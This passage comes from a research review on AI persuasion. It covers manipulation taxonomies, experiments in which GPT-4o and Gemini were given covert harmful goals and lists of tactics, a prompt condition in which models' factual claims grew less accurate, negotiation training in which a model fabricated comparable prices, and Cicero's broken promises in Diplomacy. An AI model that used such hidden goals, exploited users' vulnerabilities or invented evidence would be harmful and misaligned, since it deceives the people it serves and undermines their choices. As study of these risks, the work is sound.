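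The sentence can be unfair even when it's true and the shop's aim is plain. Perhaps Ines has mentioned that she panics about missing out and has bought things she couldn't afford. If the chatbot chooses the line for that reason, and repeats it whenever she asks for time to think, it is exploiting her fear. PersuSafety's simulated listeners include a similar "anxious" character, who worries about money and responds to urgent or exclusive-sounding deals. The chatbot still shouldn't hide the stock level, since Ines would presumably want to know it. It could tell her once and offer to hold a laptop until tomorrow.

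Her interests matter too, even if the shortage is real, the aim is open and she is calm. Buying quickly will help her if the laptop runs her course software and the price is fair, but she will have wasted her money if it can't run the software. If neither she nor the chatbot could have known this, the advice was unlucky but not manipulative. If the chatbot knew and didn't tell her, it deceived her by omission. An annotator who saw only the sentence about stock would label it "scarcity" in both cases.

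### Process harm and outcome harm

The chatbot's false claim that there are "only two left" might push Ines into buying a laptop that suits her perfectly. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction, which Akbulut and colleagues also use, she would suffer process harm because the lie bypassed her reasoning, but no outcome harm because she is better off with the laptop.

Outcome harm can also occur without process harm. In one of El-Sayed and colleagues' examples, someone hears good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. In another, an AI system persuades people to count calories, and the same arguments could help one person reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight.

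A strategy label can therefore capture some process harm but no outcome harm, because it describes what the speaker did in a turn and not what happened to the listener afterwards. Even in experiments designed to measure outcome harm, Akbulut and colleagues had to use changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as a stand-in, because it would be unethical to cause participants real harm.

Labels also don't show whether the listener can follow an argument. A "logical appeal" normally looks safe, but El-Sayed and colleagues say a rational argument must suit its audience. They regard technical language that the listener can't follow as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. PersuSafety similarly counts "overwhelming information" as unethical. An annotator can't judge whether an argument suits its listener without knowing something about that listener.

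Annotators can also miss manipulation because they usually label one turn or sentence at a time. A model could present ten true facts in favour of an investment and leave out the two that count against it. Annotators would give each turn an acceptable label such as "evidence-based persuasion", even though the selection of facts is misleading. El-Sayed and colleagues call this cherry-picking. They also warn that in long conversations a system can persuade someone in steps too small for the person to notice. Annotators would need to label the whole conversation to record either problem.

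Even so, El-Sayed and colleagues give good reasons for concentrating on process harm, as a complement to the existing rules about outcomes. A chatbot can adjust its approach during a conversation, so the process can go wrong in more ways than in a fixed advertisement. The process is also easier to act on, because an outcome has many causes, and technology companies have mostly concentrated on outcomes.

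Their other two reasons are weaker. One is the widespread consensus against the process harms of manipulation. But the table above suggests that researchers don't agree on which tactics are manipulative, even if people may well agree that manipulation is wrong. The other is that process harm makes bad outcomes more likely, because people who can't reason properly about a choice tend to choose badly. That is plausible, but Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Counting labels is therefore a doubtful way to estimate how much harm a model will do.

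### Should some tactics simply be forbidden?

One response is to forbid a fixed list of tactics and accept some mistakes. A developer can apply such a list before releasing a model, when there are no real users whose interests can be assessed. Akbulut and colleagues similarly justify including process harm in their tests on the grounds that testers can reliably observe a model's behaviour before release. A fixed list also leaves less room for excuses than a test based on the buyer's interests, because almost any seller can claim that a purchase served those interests.

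Judging each case also requires knowledge about the listener, which a model can use to manipulate them. For PersuSafety, Liu and colleagues gave models ethically neutral goals and sometimes told them about the simulated listener's vulnerabilities. A language model scored the conversations for each unethical strategy, from 0 for absent to 2 for clearly present. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, was told about the vulnerabilities, its score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77 and its score for guilt-tripping from 0.70 to 1.28.

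These figures probably overstate what a model would do unprompted, because the published instructions give the persuader a list of strategies and tell it to choose among them with the target's "weaknesses and vulnerabilities" in mind. The figures are better evidence that a model can exploit this information than that it will. Still, a system that profiles users to protect them holds the information a manipulative system would need.

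Even with a short list to work from, people find it difficult to agree on what counts as manipulation. Two of the SafePersuasion researchers did all of its annotation. They went through six rounds of 50 comments each, with one to three hours of discussion after every round. In the last two rounds, they agreed on whether a comment was rational persuasion or manipulation 85–89% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.7. These were trained researchers answering a yes-or-no question about a short text, and they would have more to disagree about if they also had to weigh a stranger's vulnerabilities and interests.

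The main argument against a fixed list is that it would forbid a good deal of honest speech. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* gives this as a typical case of guilt induction: "Kids are dying from hunger every minute. Don't you want to help stop that?" The question is pushy, but the first sentence states the reason the charity exists. Fear has legitimate uses too, since a smoker who fears lung cancer is responding to a real danger. El-Sayed and colleagues list stirring up negative emotions as a manipulative strategy, but they accept that sound reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. They also acknowledge that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames a client about his body in the same conversation.

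Shen and colleagues offer the most developed alternative, a two-step framework called PUPPET. The first step is to decide whether an attempt is manipulation, based on how hidden its purpose is, whether it exploits a vulnerability and how closely it targets the individual. The second is to decide whether the manipulation is wrong, which depends on who benefits, how vulnerable the person is, whether they can undo what they were steered into and how much power the other side has over them.

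Their experiment illustrates why the second step is needed. In it, 1,035 people discussed everyday problems, such as loneliness, with GPT-4o. In some conditions the model had a hidden goal, either harmful or prosocial, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. With a lonely person, the harmful goal was to make them depend on the chatbot, while the prosocial one was to support their wellbeing. A list of the tactics used could be the same for both conversations.

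A kind hidden goal doesn't necessarily make manipulation acceptable. El-Sayed and colleagues describe manipulation as a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can sometimes outweigh it. Shen and colleagues note that steering someone away from a considered personal choice can benefit society and still be paternalistic. PUPPET lists considerations but doesn't assign them weights, so two careful people could apply it to the same conversation and reach different answers.

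A workable policy would probably combine the two approaches. Fabricating evidence and impersonating officials are wrong in almost any conversation, so a developer can forbid them outright. Threats seem to belong with them, but they need a narrower definition than Wei and colleagues' "threats or negative consequences", which would include a debt adviser truthfully warning a client about bailiffs. Their definition of the aligned "negative emotion appeal" also mentions negative consequences, so an auditor could classify the adviser's warning as either a threat or an aligned appeal.

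The developer could write conditions into the rule for scarcity, guilt, fear and authority. The shop's chatbot might be allowed to write "only two left" if the stock system confirms it and no delivery is due, if the chatbot is open about selling on the shop's behalf, and if the customer hasn't asked for time to think. Software can check the stock, the shop knows what instructions it gave, and a request for time appears in the conversation. Ines's interests are harder to write into a rule, because the shop can't be sure which laptop is best for her, and asking her more questions would also teach it more about how to pressure her.

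## Do named tactics make a model better at changing people's minds?

A rule about when a shop's chatbot may write "only two left" matters more if such sentences change what people choose. Much of the evidence on labels so far came from simulated listeners, or from people grading replies meant for someone else. Four experiments that measured how far participants changed their own opinions or choices suggest that naming manipulative tactics in a prompt adds little to a capable model that already has a goal. Telling a model to give lots of facts helps more. Training can also help, but none of these experiments trained a model on strategy labels.

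### A hidden goal, with and without a list of tactics

The most direct test is *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which 233 people took advice from GPT-4o. Half imagined shopping for a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and clothes, and half imagined coping with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be cheap at first but carry subscription fees that eventually exceeded the budget, and a harmful way of coping might be to withdraw or to take all the blame.

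Participants rated every option out of 10, talked for at least ten turns with one of three randomly assigned versions of GPT-4o, and rated the options again. The versions differed only in their prompts.

- The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help and act for the user's benefit.
- The hidden-goal agent had instructions to steer the user towards one particular harmful option. Its prompt offered 100 points for doing so, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one.
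- The tactics agent had the same goal and the same points, plus a list of eleven manipulation tactics with descriptions and examples. The list included flattery, guilt-tripping, urgency and made-up evidence.

| Outcome | Scenarios | Neutral agent | Hidden-goal agent | Tactics agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to a harmful option | Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option | Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
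| Change in rating of the targeted harmful option | Financial | +0.21 | +1.50 | +1.66 |
| Change in rating of the targeted harmful option | Emotional | −0.29 | +1.44 | +0.62 |
| Change in rating of the good option | Financial | +1.00 | −0.60 | −1.34 |
| Change in rating of the good option | Emotional | +1.03 | −0.17 | −0.28 |

(The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the neutral and hidden-goal agents in the financial scenarios. The figures above come from the detailed results and are more likely to be right, because each agent's outcomes add up to 100% only with them. Switching from one harmful option to another also counts as a harmful switch, so these are not all people whom the model talked out of a good choice.)

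The hidden goal had a large effect, and adding the list of tactics did not clearly increase it. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. That slightly overstates the result, because the hidden-goal agent's prompt also told it to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses, and to select a strategy before replying. The experiment therefore compared a model that picked tactics from a list with one that came up with its own. GPT-4o's training data presumably already included a lot about flattery and urgency, so the list may have added nothing new. Small models could benefit more from named tactics. Naming scarcity helped Llama 3.1 8B considerably in Ju and colleagues' tests, although the listener was another copy of Llama.

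The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. About 38 people talked to each agent in each kind of scenario, and each gave three answers. The margin of error on the difference between the two manipulative agents is about 13 percentage points either way, and probably wider, since three answers from one person aren't independent. The experiment could easily have missed a ten-point increase in harmful choices caused by the list of tactics.

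Sabour and colleagues write in their discussion that the tactics increased the agent's influence in financial scenarios. The good option's rating did fall more with the tactics (1.34 points) than without them (0.60). But in the emotional scenarios, the targeted option gained less than half as much with the tactics as without them. None of the differences between the two agents' final ratings was statistically significant, so chance is the simplest explanation for both patterns.

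Named tactics may also make people suspicious. After the financial scenarios, 11 of the 38 people who talked to the tactics agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 5 of the 38 who talked to the hidden-goal agent. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance. Most people in both groups still called the agent helpful.

The tactics agent rarely used the harsher tactics on its list. In the emotional scenarios, 45.8% of its replies used "pleasure induction", which means linking the harmful option with good feelings. Only 5.1% used guilt-tripping and 0.3% used urgency, so the experiment provides little evidence about their effects. Participants also didn't spend any money or fall out with a friend, and the team excluded people with mental or physical illnesses, some of whom might be easier to manipulate.

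### Eight manipulative cues and ten thousand people

Akbulut and colleagues ran a similar but much larger comparison, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants considered a public policy. Others divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, which argued for one side.

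Gemini had a covert goal in all of these conversations. In half of them, its prompt also told it to use manipulative cues. The team chose eight from El-Sayed and colleagues' map of mechanisms:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- blaming or disparaging an outside group
- raising doubts about the people and institutions around the listener
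- raising doubts about the listener's own perception

The team counted a belief as flipped if a participant moved from the opposite side of the midpoint to Gemini's side. They counted it as strengthened if a participant who started neutral or on Gemini's side moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full agreement. Participants could also give up part of a bonus payment to act on their view, by donating to a campaign, investing in their chosen funds or ordering a trial of the supplement. The campaign, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

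| Domain | Outcome | Information cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and cues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | Belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy | Belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy | Committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance | Committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
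| Health | Belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health | Committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The team measured propensity only in the policy conversations, where another language model checked each of Gemini's replies for the eight cues. At least one cue appeared in 8.8% of replies when Gemini had only the covert goal, and in 30.3% when it was told to use the cues. These rates are approximate, because the checking model agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult cases. Still, naming the cues more than tripled how often Gemini used them, while the share of people who changed sides rose by only about three percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. If manipulation harms people even when it fails, the prompt did a good deal of harm that measuring belief change would miss.

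The finance and health results are less clear-cut. Across the three domains, the team compared the two versions of Gemini on twelve outcomes, including a softer commitment such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. Three of the twelve differences were statistically significant: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both strengthened and flipped beliefs in health. The version with cues was also ahead on the other nine, though sometimes by a fraction of a point. The outcomes come from the same people, so they aren't twelve separate tests, but a small advantage still seems more likely than none.

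The cause of that advantage is less clear. The version with only a covert goal also had an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The two prompts therefore differed in at least two ways, and the gains may have come from the cues or from greater freedom to mislead.

In health, where the gap was largest, the version without cues did worse than the information cards. Participants rated how knowledgeable it was at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for the version with cues, and they found both versions repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health topics may have made it stick closely to its instructions and become less engaging. If so, part of the gap may be due to the version with cues being better at conversation, rather than to its use of guilt or fear.

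The team also ran policy conversations with simulated participants, in which Gemini used cues in 64.5% of its replies when told to and in 22.3% when given only the covert goal. Both rates are more than double those with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. The difference is a reason for caution about the many studies of persuasive dialogue that use a language model as the listener.

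### Which strategy works best?

When a model is given a whole list of tactics, researchers can't tell which of them works. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on individual strategies. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. A control group gave the same ratings without a persuasive conversation.

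For each conversation, the team randomly picked one of eight prompts:

| Prompt | What it asked the model to do |
| --- | --- |
| Information | Present plenty of facts and evidence |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views at length before arguing |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones |
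| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's own moral values |
| Debate | Combine rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament |
| Mega | Read descriptions of all the strategies above and use any or none |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible |

Each person's model received a randomly assigned prompt, so differences between the groups can show what the prompts caused. Conversations with the basic prompt moved people an average of 8.34 points towards the model's position. The information prompt moved them 10.60 points, or 27% further. The next-best prompt moved them 1.37 points more than the basic one. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt, so naming a tactic can make a model less persuasive.

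Deep canvassing comes from campaigners who hold long conversations on voters' doorsteps. One possible reason it performed poorly is that a model with at most ten turns has few left for arguing after it draws out someone's views. The storytelling prompt may require a model to make up personal experiences, since it has none to share.

The mega prompt resembles a planner, since the model had every strategy available and could choose whichever suited the conversation. It still persuaded people less than the information prompt, which told the model to concentrate on facts. A planner that has learned from data when each tactic works might do better, because these models chose without any such training.

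Personalizing the message also helped less than Wang and colleagues had hoped when they collected profiles for PersuasionForGood. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in later experiments added details such as age, education and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point.

### Facts, including false ones

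The information prompt seems to work because it makes models state more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of belief shift. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others.

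The number of claims accounts for an estimated 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between the experiments' conditions. The team randomised the prompts and models but not the number of claims, so some of the effect may come from other things that changed with it, such as longer or more confident replies.

The information prompt, which tells a model to appeal to facts, was the most effective strategy in the study, but it also made the models' claims less accurate. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Another OpenAI model rated the claims' accuracy, and its ratings were close to those of fact-checkers. Most taxonomies would class an appeal to facts as legitimate because it looks like rational persuasion, so an auditor who saw only the strategy's name would miss the drop in accuracy.

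The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the team told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it was slightly less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, though the difference could be due to chance. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But a broader analysis also found that, among conditions with similar numbers of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. A model may simply make more false claims when it tries to produce as many facts as it can.

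The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so 25 claims works out to roughly one every 20 seconds. That leaves people little time to check or weigh them, even when they are accurate. A model that sends evidence faster than people can examine it comes close to what PersuSafety calls "overwhelming information".

Under the conditions that the team predicted would be most persuasive, the average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who initially opposed the position. Nearly 30% of the models' claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. When the team contacted participants in the first experiment a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. All participants were paid, however, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot.

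### Does guilt backfire?

None of Hackenburg and colleagues' eight prompts asked a model to make people feel guilty. The evidence on guilt comes from conversations in which persuaders chose their own tactics. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* relabelled the PersuasionForGood conversations and found that donation rates were 23 percentage points lower where the persuader had used guilt induction. Together, the categories of strategy explained only about 1.5% of the variation in whether people donated.

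Akbulut and colleagues found a similar pattern for guilt in their policy conversations. People were less likely to change their views or act on them when Gemini appealed to guilt or fear. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it disparaged an outside group or raised doubts about the people and institutions around them.

These correlations don't show that guilt backfires, because the cause could run the other way. Suppose the food bank volunteer asks her neighbour for ten pounds, then for a smaller amount, and he refuses both times. She then asks, "Don't you care about hungry children?" The conversation is labelled as using guilt and ends without a donation, but the neighbour had refused before she mentioned the children. If persuaders tend to use guilt on people who are already refusing, it will appear alongside low donations even if it does no damage. Gemini may also have turned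 to guilt and fear when people resisted.

Guilt may still backfire, since people often resent someone who tries to make them feel bad. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign which persuaders use guilt, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their prompts.

The figure of 1.5% could also understate how much tactics matter. The language models that labelled the tactics agreed with each other only moderately, and labelling errors weaken any association with donations. The labels also record whether a persuader used an emotion appeal, but not how well. And if persuaders keep their best tactics for reluctant people, those tactics will look less effective than they are. Still, the low figure is consistent with the randomised experiments, which also found fairly modest differences between strategies.

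### Training on what persuades people

Results from prompting can't establish what training would do. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested two ways of using data from earlier conversations, but neither involved strategy labels.

In one method, researchers fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. In a second, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener's opinion. The persuader model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. The second method does not retrain the persuader, but it works much like an outcome-only reward because it favours whichever reply is expected to change the listener's mind most, regardless of the tactic.

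The team tried two methods on the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Imitation added 0.26 points, which could be chance, while choosing the reply with the highest predicted persuasive effect added 2.32. Choosing replies this way raised the smaller Llama from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is thought to be far larger. The gain was smaller, at 0.63 points on average, for models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively. In Llama, imitation raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points, while selecting for persuasion lowered it by 2.2.

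All the candidate replies in a conversation came from the same prompt, so they followed the same named strategy. Choosing well among them increased persuasiveness about as much as using the best strategy prompt instead of no strategy. This comparison is rough because the two gains come from different sets of models. Still, it suggests that much of what makes a reply persuasive isn't captured by the name of its strategy, and that two "storytelling" replies, for example, can differ greatly in how well they work.

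A developer's general training can matter more than either. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. The newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

A smaller experiment led to different conclusions about training. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people in the US read texts on ten divisive issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. Participants did not converse with a model. Some read neutral texts, some read texts by GPT-4, and the rest read texts by one of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The models tailored their texts to each reader's profile.

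The team had already altered Llama to comply with requests to persuade. They then fine-tuned it on claims paired with arguments for them, from a dataset published by Anthropic. The fine-tuned model's texts changed readers' attitudes more than texts by the altered model without this training. The difference (d) was 0.30 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. The average reader of the fine-tuned model's texts changed their attitude more than about 62% of the other model's readers did.

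The team then used a form of preference training closely related to DPO. From a dataset that recorded how far each argument had changed people's ratings, they built pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had moved people clearly further, and trained the model to prefer that one. This barely increased the model's persuasiveness (d = 0.03).

Imitation helped in Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment but not in Hackenburg and colleagues', and the opposite was true of learning from what had changed people's minds. Differences in design may explain much of this. Hackenburg and colleagues' models could already hold a conversation and were prompted to persuade, so they may have had little left to learn from imitation. Dalmiere and colleagues started from an altered Llama model and didn't test the original alongside it. If the alteration had made the model write worse, some of the gain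 from imitation may only have restored its original ability.

Their preference training also used the same dataset as the imitation stage, so it could add less. The team chose the settings for each stage by having another model judge whether the output was coherent, which doesn't indicate whether it was persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues' system, by contrast, scored new replies during live conversations.

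Another reason for caution is that GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than the neutral texts did. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a single written message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about seven points. The topics, models and measures differ, but Dalmiere and colleagues' design may have been poor at detecting persuasion. They also found that the effect of training depended on readers' initial beliefs, so a single average hides differences between readers.

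### The comparison with labels

The studies vary different things, and none of them varies labels in the training data.

| Study | Tactics named in the prompt | Training compared | Strategy labels in the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabour and colleagues | Eleven manipulation tactics | None | None |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Eight manipulative cues | None | None |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Six strategies, separately or as a list | Imitation, and selection for predicted belief shift | None |
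| Dalmiere and colleagues | None | Imitation and preference training | None |
| *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* | None | None | None: models labelled finished conversations between people |

So none of them can show whether training on labels makes a model better at changing people's minds. The closest evidence is still Liu and colleagues' study of Reddit arguments. Its results favoured labels, but they were based on ratings rather than on whether people changed their minds.

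The experiments on prompts give some reason to expect a small effect in capable models, which seem to know the common tactics already. A small model might learn a good deal from a labelled dataset, because it also contains hundreds of examples of how people used each tactic and what had just been said. But Hackenburg and colleagues' 9,000 successful conversations contained such examples without the names, and imitating them hardly made Llama more persuasive, so labels would have to add something that the examples alone did not.

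Models have since become strong persuaders. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI Systems Out-persuade Expert Humans* that AI had out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Even a small gain from labels could matter if a model that persuasive talks to millions of people.

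## What does strategy training do to a model that bargains?

In most of the experiments so far, one side wanted something and the other was free to ignore it. In bargaining, both sides want something, and a better price for the buyer is a worse one for the seller. Each side also hides the worst deal it would accept, and experienced bargainers expect some bluffing. A model that withholds information or refuses an offer may therefore be doing what the task requires.

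Recent experiments suggest that rewarding a model for what it wins makes it concede less, and that some false statements can accompany this firmer bargaining. It is less clear that the false statements produce the gains. None of these experiments trained a model on strategy labels. In those that changed a model's tactics and measured the effect, the other side was another model or a recorded message.

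### How a first offer moves the price

Suppose Ines gives up on the shop and finds a private seller with a second-hand laptop. She would pay up to £300, and the seller would accept as little as £200. These limits are their reservation prices, and neither knows the other's. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, so they are bargaining over how to divide £100.

The seller asks for £320. If Ines opens at £260 and both then give way £10 at a time, they meet at £290. If she opens at £160 and they give way at the same pace, they meet at £240. Her lower anchor saves her £50, even though the laptop and both people's limits are the same. Each step away from an opening position is a concession, and concessions matter as much as the anchor. If she had opened at £160 but jumped to £300 at the first refusal, the low opening would have gained her nothing.

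Real sellers concede less mechanically. A low offer may make a seller doubt what the laptop is worth, and a very low one may end the conversation.

Hua and colleagues score price negotiations with a simple formula:

buyer's score = (highest price − agreed price) / (highest price − lowest price)

On a scale between the two reservation prices, a deal at £290 scores 0.1 for Ines and 0.9 for the seller, and a deal at £240 scores 0.6 for Ines and 0.4 for the seller. Within that range the two scores always add up to 1, so a model trained on the buyer's score is rewarded for every pound the seller loses. This outcome-only reward is the same whether the seller accepted less because the buyer was patient or because the buyer lied.

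### Which bluffs are fair?

Ines's offer of £160 isn't a lie, since she would pay that, and she has no duty to reveal that she would pay £300. If she writes "£180 is the most I can pay", she is lying about her own limit, which the seller knows she has reason to understate. Making up a claim such as "The same model sold for £170 last week" would give the seller false information about the market.

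The American Bar Association's model rules make a similar distinction. They forbid lawyers from making false statements of material fact, but a claim about the price a client would accept doesn't ordinarily count as one. Albert Carr's essay *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968) went further, comparing business to poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player for bluffing.

The comparison works only if both sides know they are playing. Someone selling a laptop for the first time may take "the most I can pay" literally and may not realise that a model trained on thousands of negotiations wrote it. Even a seller who expects bluffing may be deceived. A bluff that nobody believes doesn't move the price, so if a bluff did move it, the seller presumably believed it at least in part.

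An agent that bargains for someone else also has a duty to that person, its principal. A human agent who told the seller about Ines's £300 would let her down. Fair dealing with the seller therefore can't require full disclosure, and any rule for a bargaining model has to let it keep some information secret.

### From feigned interest to Cicero

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis and colleagues found that agents rewarded for their winnings deceived by feigning interest. The agents would ask for an item that was worth nothing to them, then later "give it up" in return for one that was worth something. They learned this by practicing against another model, though the team also tested them on people. The design of He and colleagues, which chose a bargaining move before wording it, would not have exposed the trick, because a feigned request looks like any other proposal.

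CaSiNo, a dataset Chawla and colleagues published in 2021, has labels closer to those used for persuasion. Pairs of people played campers dividing food, water and firewood. Annotators marked tactics such as citing one's own need, citing someone else's need, and playing down the partner's need. The label for citing one's own need applies whether or not the camper really needs the item.

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make private, non-binding deals. A planner chose Cicero's moves and predicted those of the player it was messaging, and a language model then wrote messages to fit those moves. The planned moves in effect took the place of strategy labels. In 40 online games against people, Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than once.

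Meta described Cicero as largely honest, because the design tied its messages to what it planned at the time. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) disputes this. In one example, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and then told England that it would defend England there. Part of the disagreement is about what honesty requires, since a message can match the current plan and still mislead an ally who isn't told when the plan changes. The England example is harder to excuse, because Cicero had already planned the attack when it promised to defend England.

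Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, and concluded that Cicero won through strategy and was rather poor at deception and persuasion. So even if Cicero deceived people, that may not be why it won.

### Training a model to concede less

Hua and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on six games, which included dividing items as in *Deal or No Deal?*, the camping task, haggling over second-hand goods, and negotiating a job offer. The model played against other models and received a single score at the end of each game. For the two price games, the team first had it imitate example negotiations, because the untrained model almost never opened with a low offer and rewards alone didn't teach it to.

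One second-hand item was listed at $275, and the buyer's target was $209. The table shows the average offers across all listings, converted into dollars for this item.

| Buyer model | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth | Games opened below target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 | 3% |
| After imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 | 71% |
| After imitation and rewards | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 | 78% |

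In the negotiation over this item, the untrained model opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained one offered $150 and then $165, refused to pay $250, and bought it for $190. Across all the second-hand items, the average score rose from 0.318 to 0.583, about level with GPT-5.2 but well below GPT-5.5.

Much of this improvement did not require lying. The untrained buyer mentioned its own target price in 52.7% of its messages, and imitation training cut that to 1.0%. In the other price game, a marketplace purchase, 62% of the untrained buyer's opening messages revealed its budget or reservation price, and after training almost none did.

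The model also learned to turn down bad deals. In a scheduling game, a version trained only on the marketplace arranged a meeting 92% of the time, but 63% of games ended with nothing of value for the person it represented. After practice at scheduling, it arranged a meeting 74% of the time, and the share of games that ended with nothing of value fell to 35%.

Its language became firmer too. In the second-hand games, phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" rose to 13.3% of messages after the reward stage. In a second count from the same study, which apparently used a wider definition, firm language rose from 3% to 23%. Firmness wasn't rewarded in every game, though. In *Deal or No Deal?*, a version trained by imitation used firm language in 23% of messages, and one trained on rewards used it in 2%.

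Calling an offer final is a bluff if the model would go higher. Hua and colleagues don't report how often the model raised an offer it had called final, though this would be easy to count.

These results support only a narrow version of the claim that training gives a model a reusable skill. Practice on second-hand goods raised the marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491 with no marketplace training, but it did little for the camping task and slightly lowered the scores in the remaining three games. Practice at scheduling lowered the haggling score from 0.318 to 0.167. The skill seems to carry over to negotiations with a similar structure, which would include a scam that consists of haggling over a price.

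In the same study, training the small model on written reasoning about the other side raised its average score across four games from 0.454 to 0.546, but telling the untrained model to reason that way lowered its score to 0.353.

### Where the false statements come from

After training, Qwen3 also cited market prices or comparable items more often in the second-hand games, in 29.6% of its messages, up from 3.7%. The game gave the buyer no information about comparable prices, so Hua and colleagues conclude that the model fabricated some of these references, and they list this as a limitation.

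The increase appeared after the imitation stage, before the model had received any rewards, so the model probably learned the habit from its examples. The later outcome-only rewards did not discourage it, because an invented comparison that lowers the price gets the same reward as a real one.

A developer might hope to avoid this by copying successful human negotiators. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, did something close to that. They first had a language model label the messages in 4,000 online games between people. The taxonomy has eight tactics:

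- discussing moves
- sharing information about other players
- reasoning
- building rapport
- apologising
- complimenting
- reassuring
- giving personal thoughts

Players who used more of any tactic tended to gain more supply centres, the territories that decide the game, but people who write more also use more of every tactic. After the team adjusted for message length, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with gains, while reassurance and sharing information were associated with losses. These are only correlations, and a player who is already winning may have more moves to discuss.

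The team then selected 18,420 messages that people had sent in phases when they gained supply centres, and fine-tuned three models to imitate them. The training prompt contained no strategy labels. The team used the labels only afterwards, to measure whether the models' mix of tactics had moved towards the human one. It had, most clearly for rapport, compliments and apologies.

Li and colleagues' taxonomy has no label for lying, although betrayal is an ordinary part of Diplomacy. If a player tells a neighbour "Your border is safe" and invades that evening, the message still counts as reassurance. Betrayal can win supply centres, so choosing messages from successful phases may have kept some of the lies that worked. A model trained on them could become more human in its tactics by learning to make promises it won't keep.

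The models only wrote replies to recorded messages, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the trained models win more games. We therefore can't tell from the labels whether the models became better negotiators, better liars or just more natural writers.

### Does deception win?

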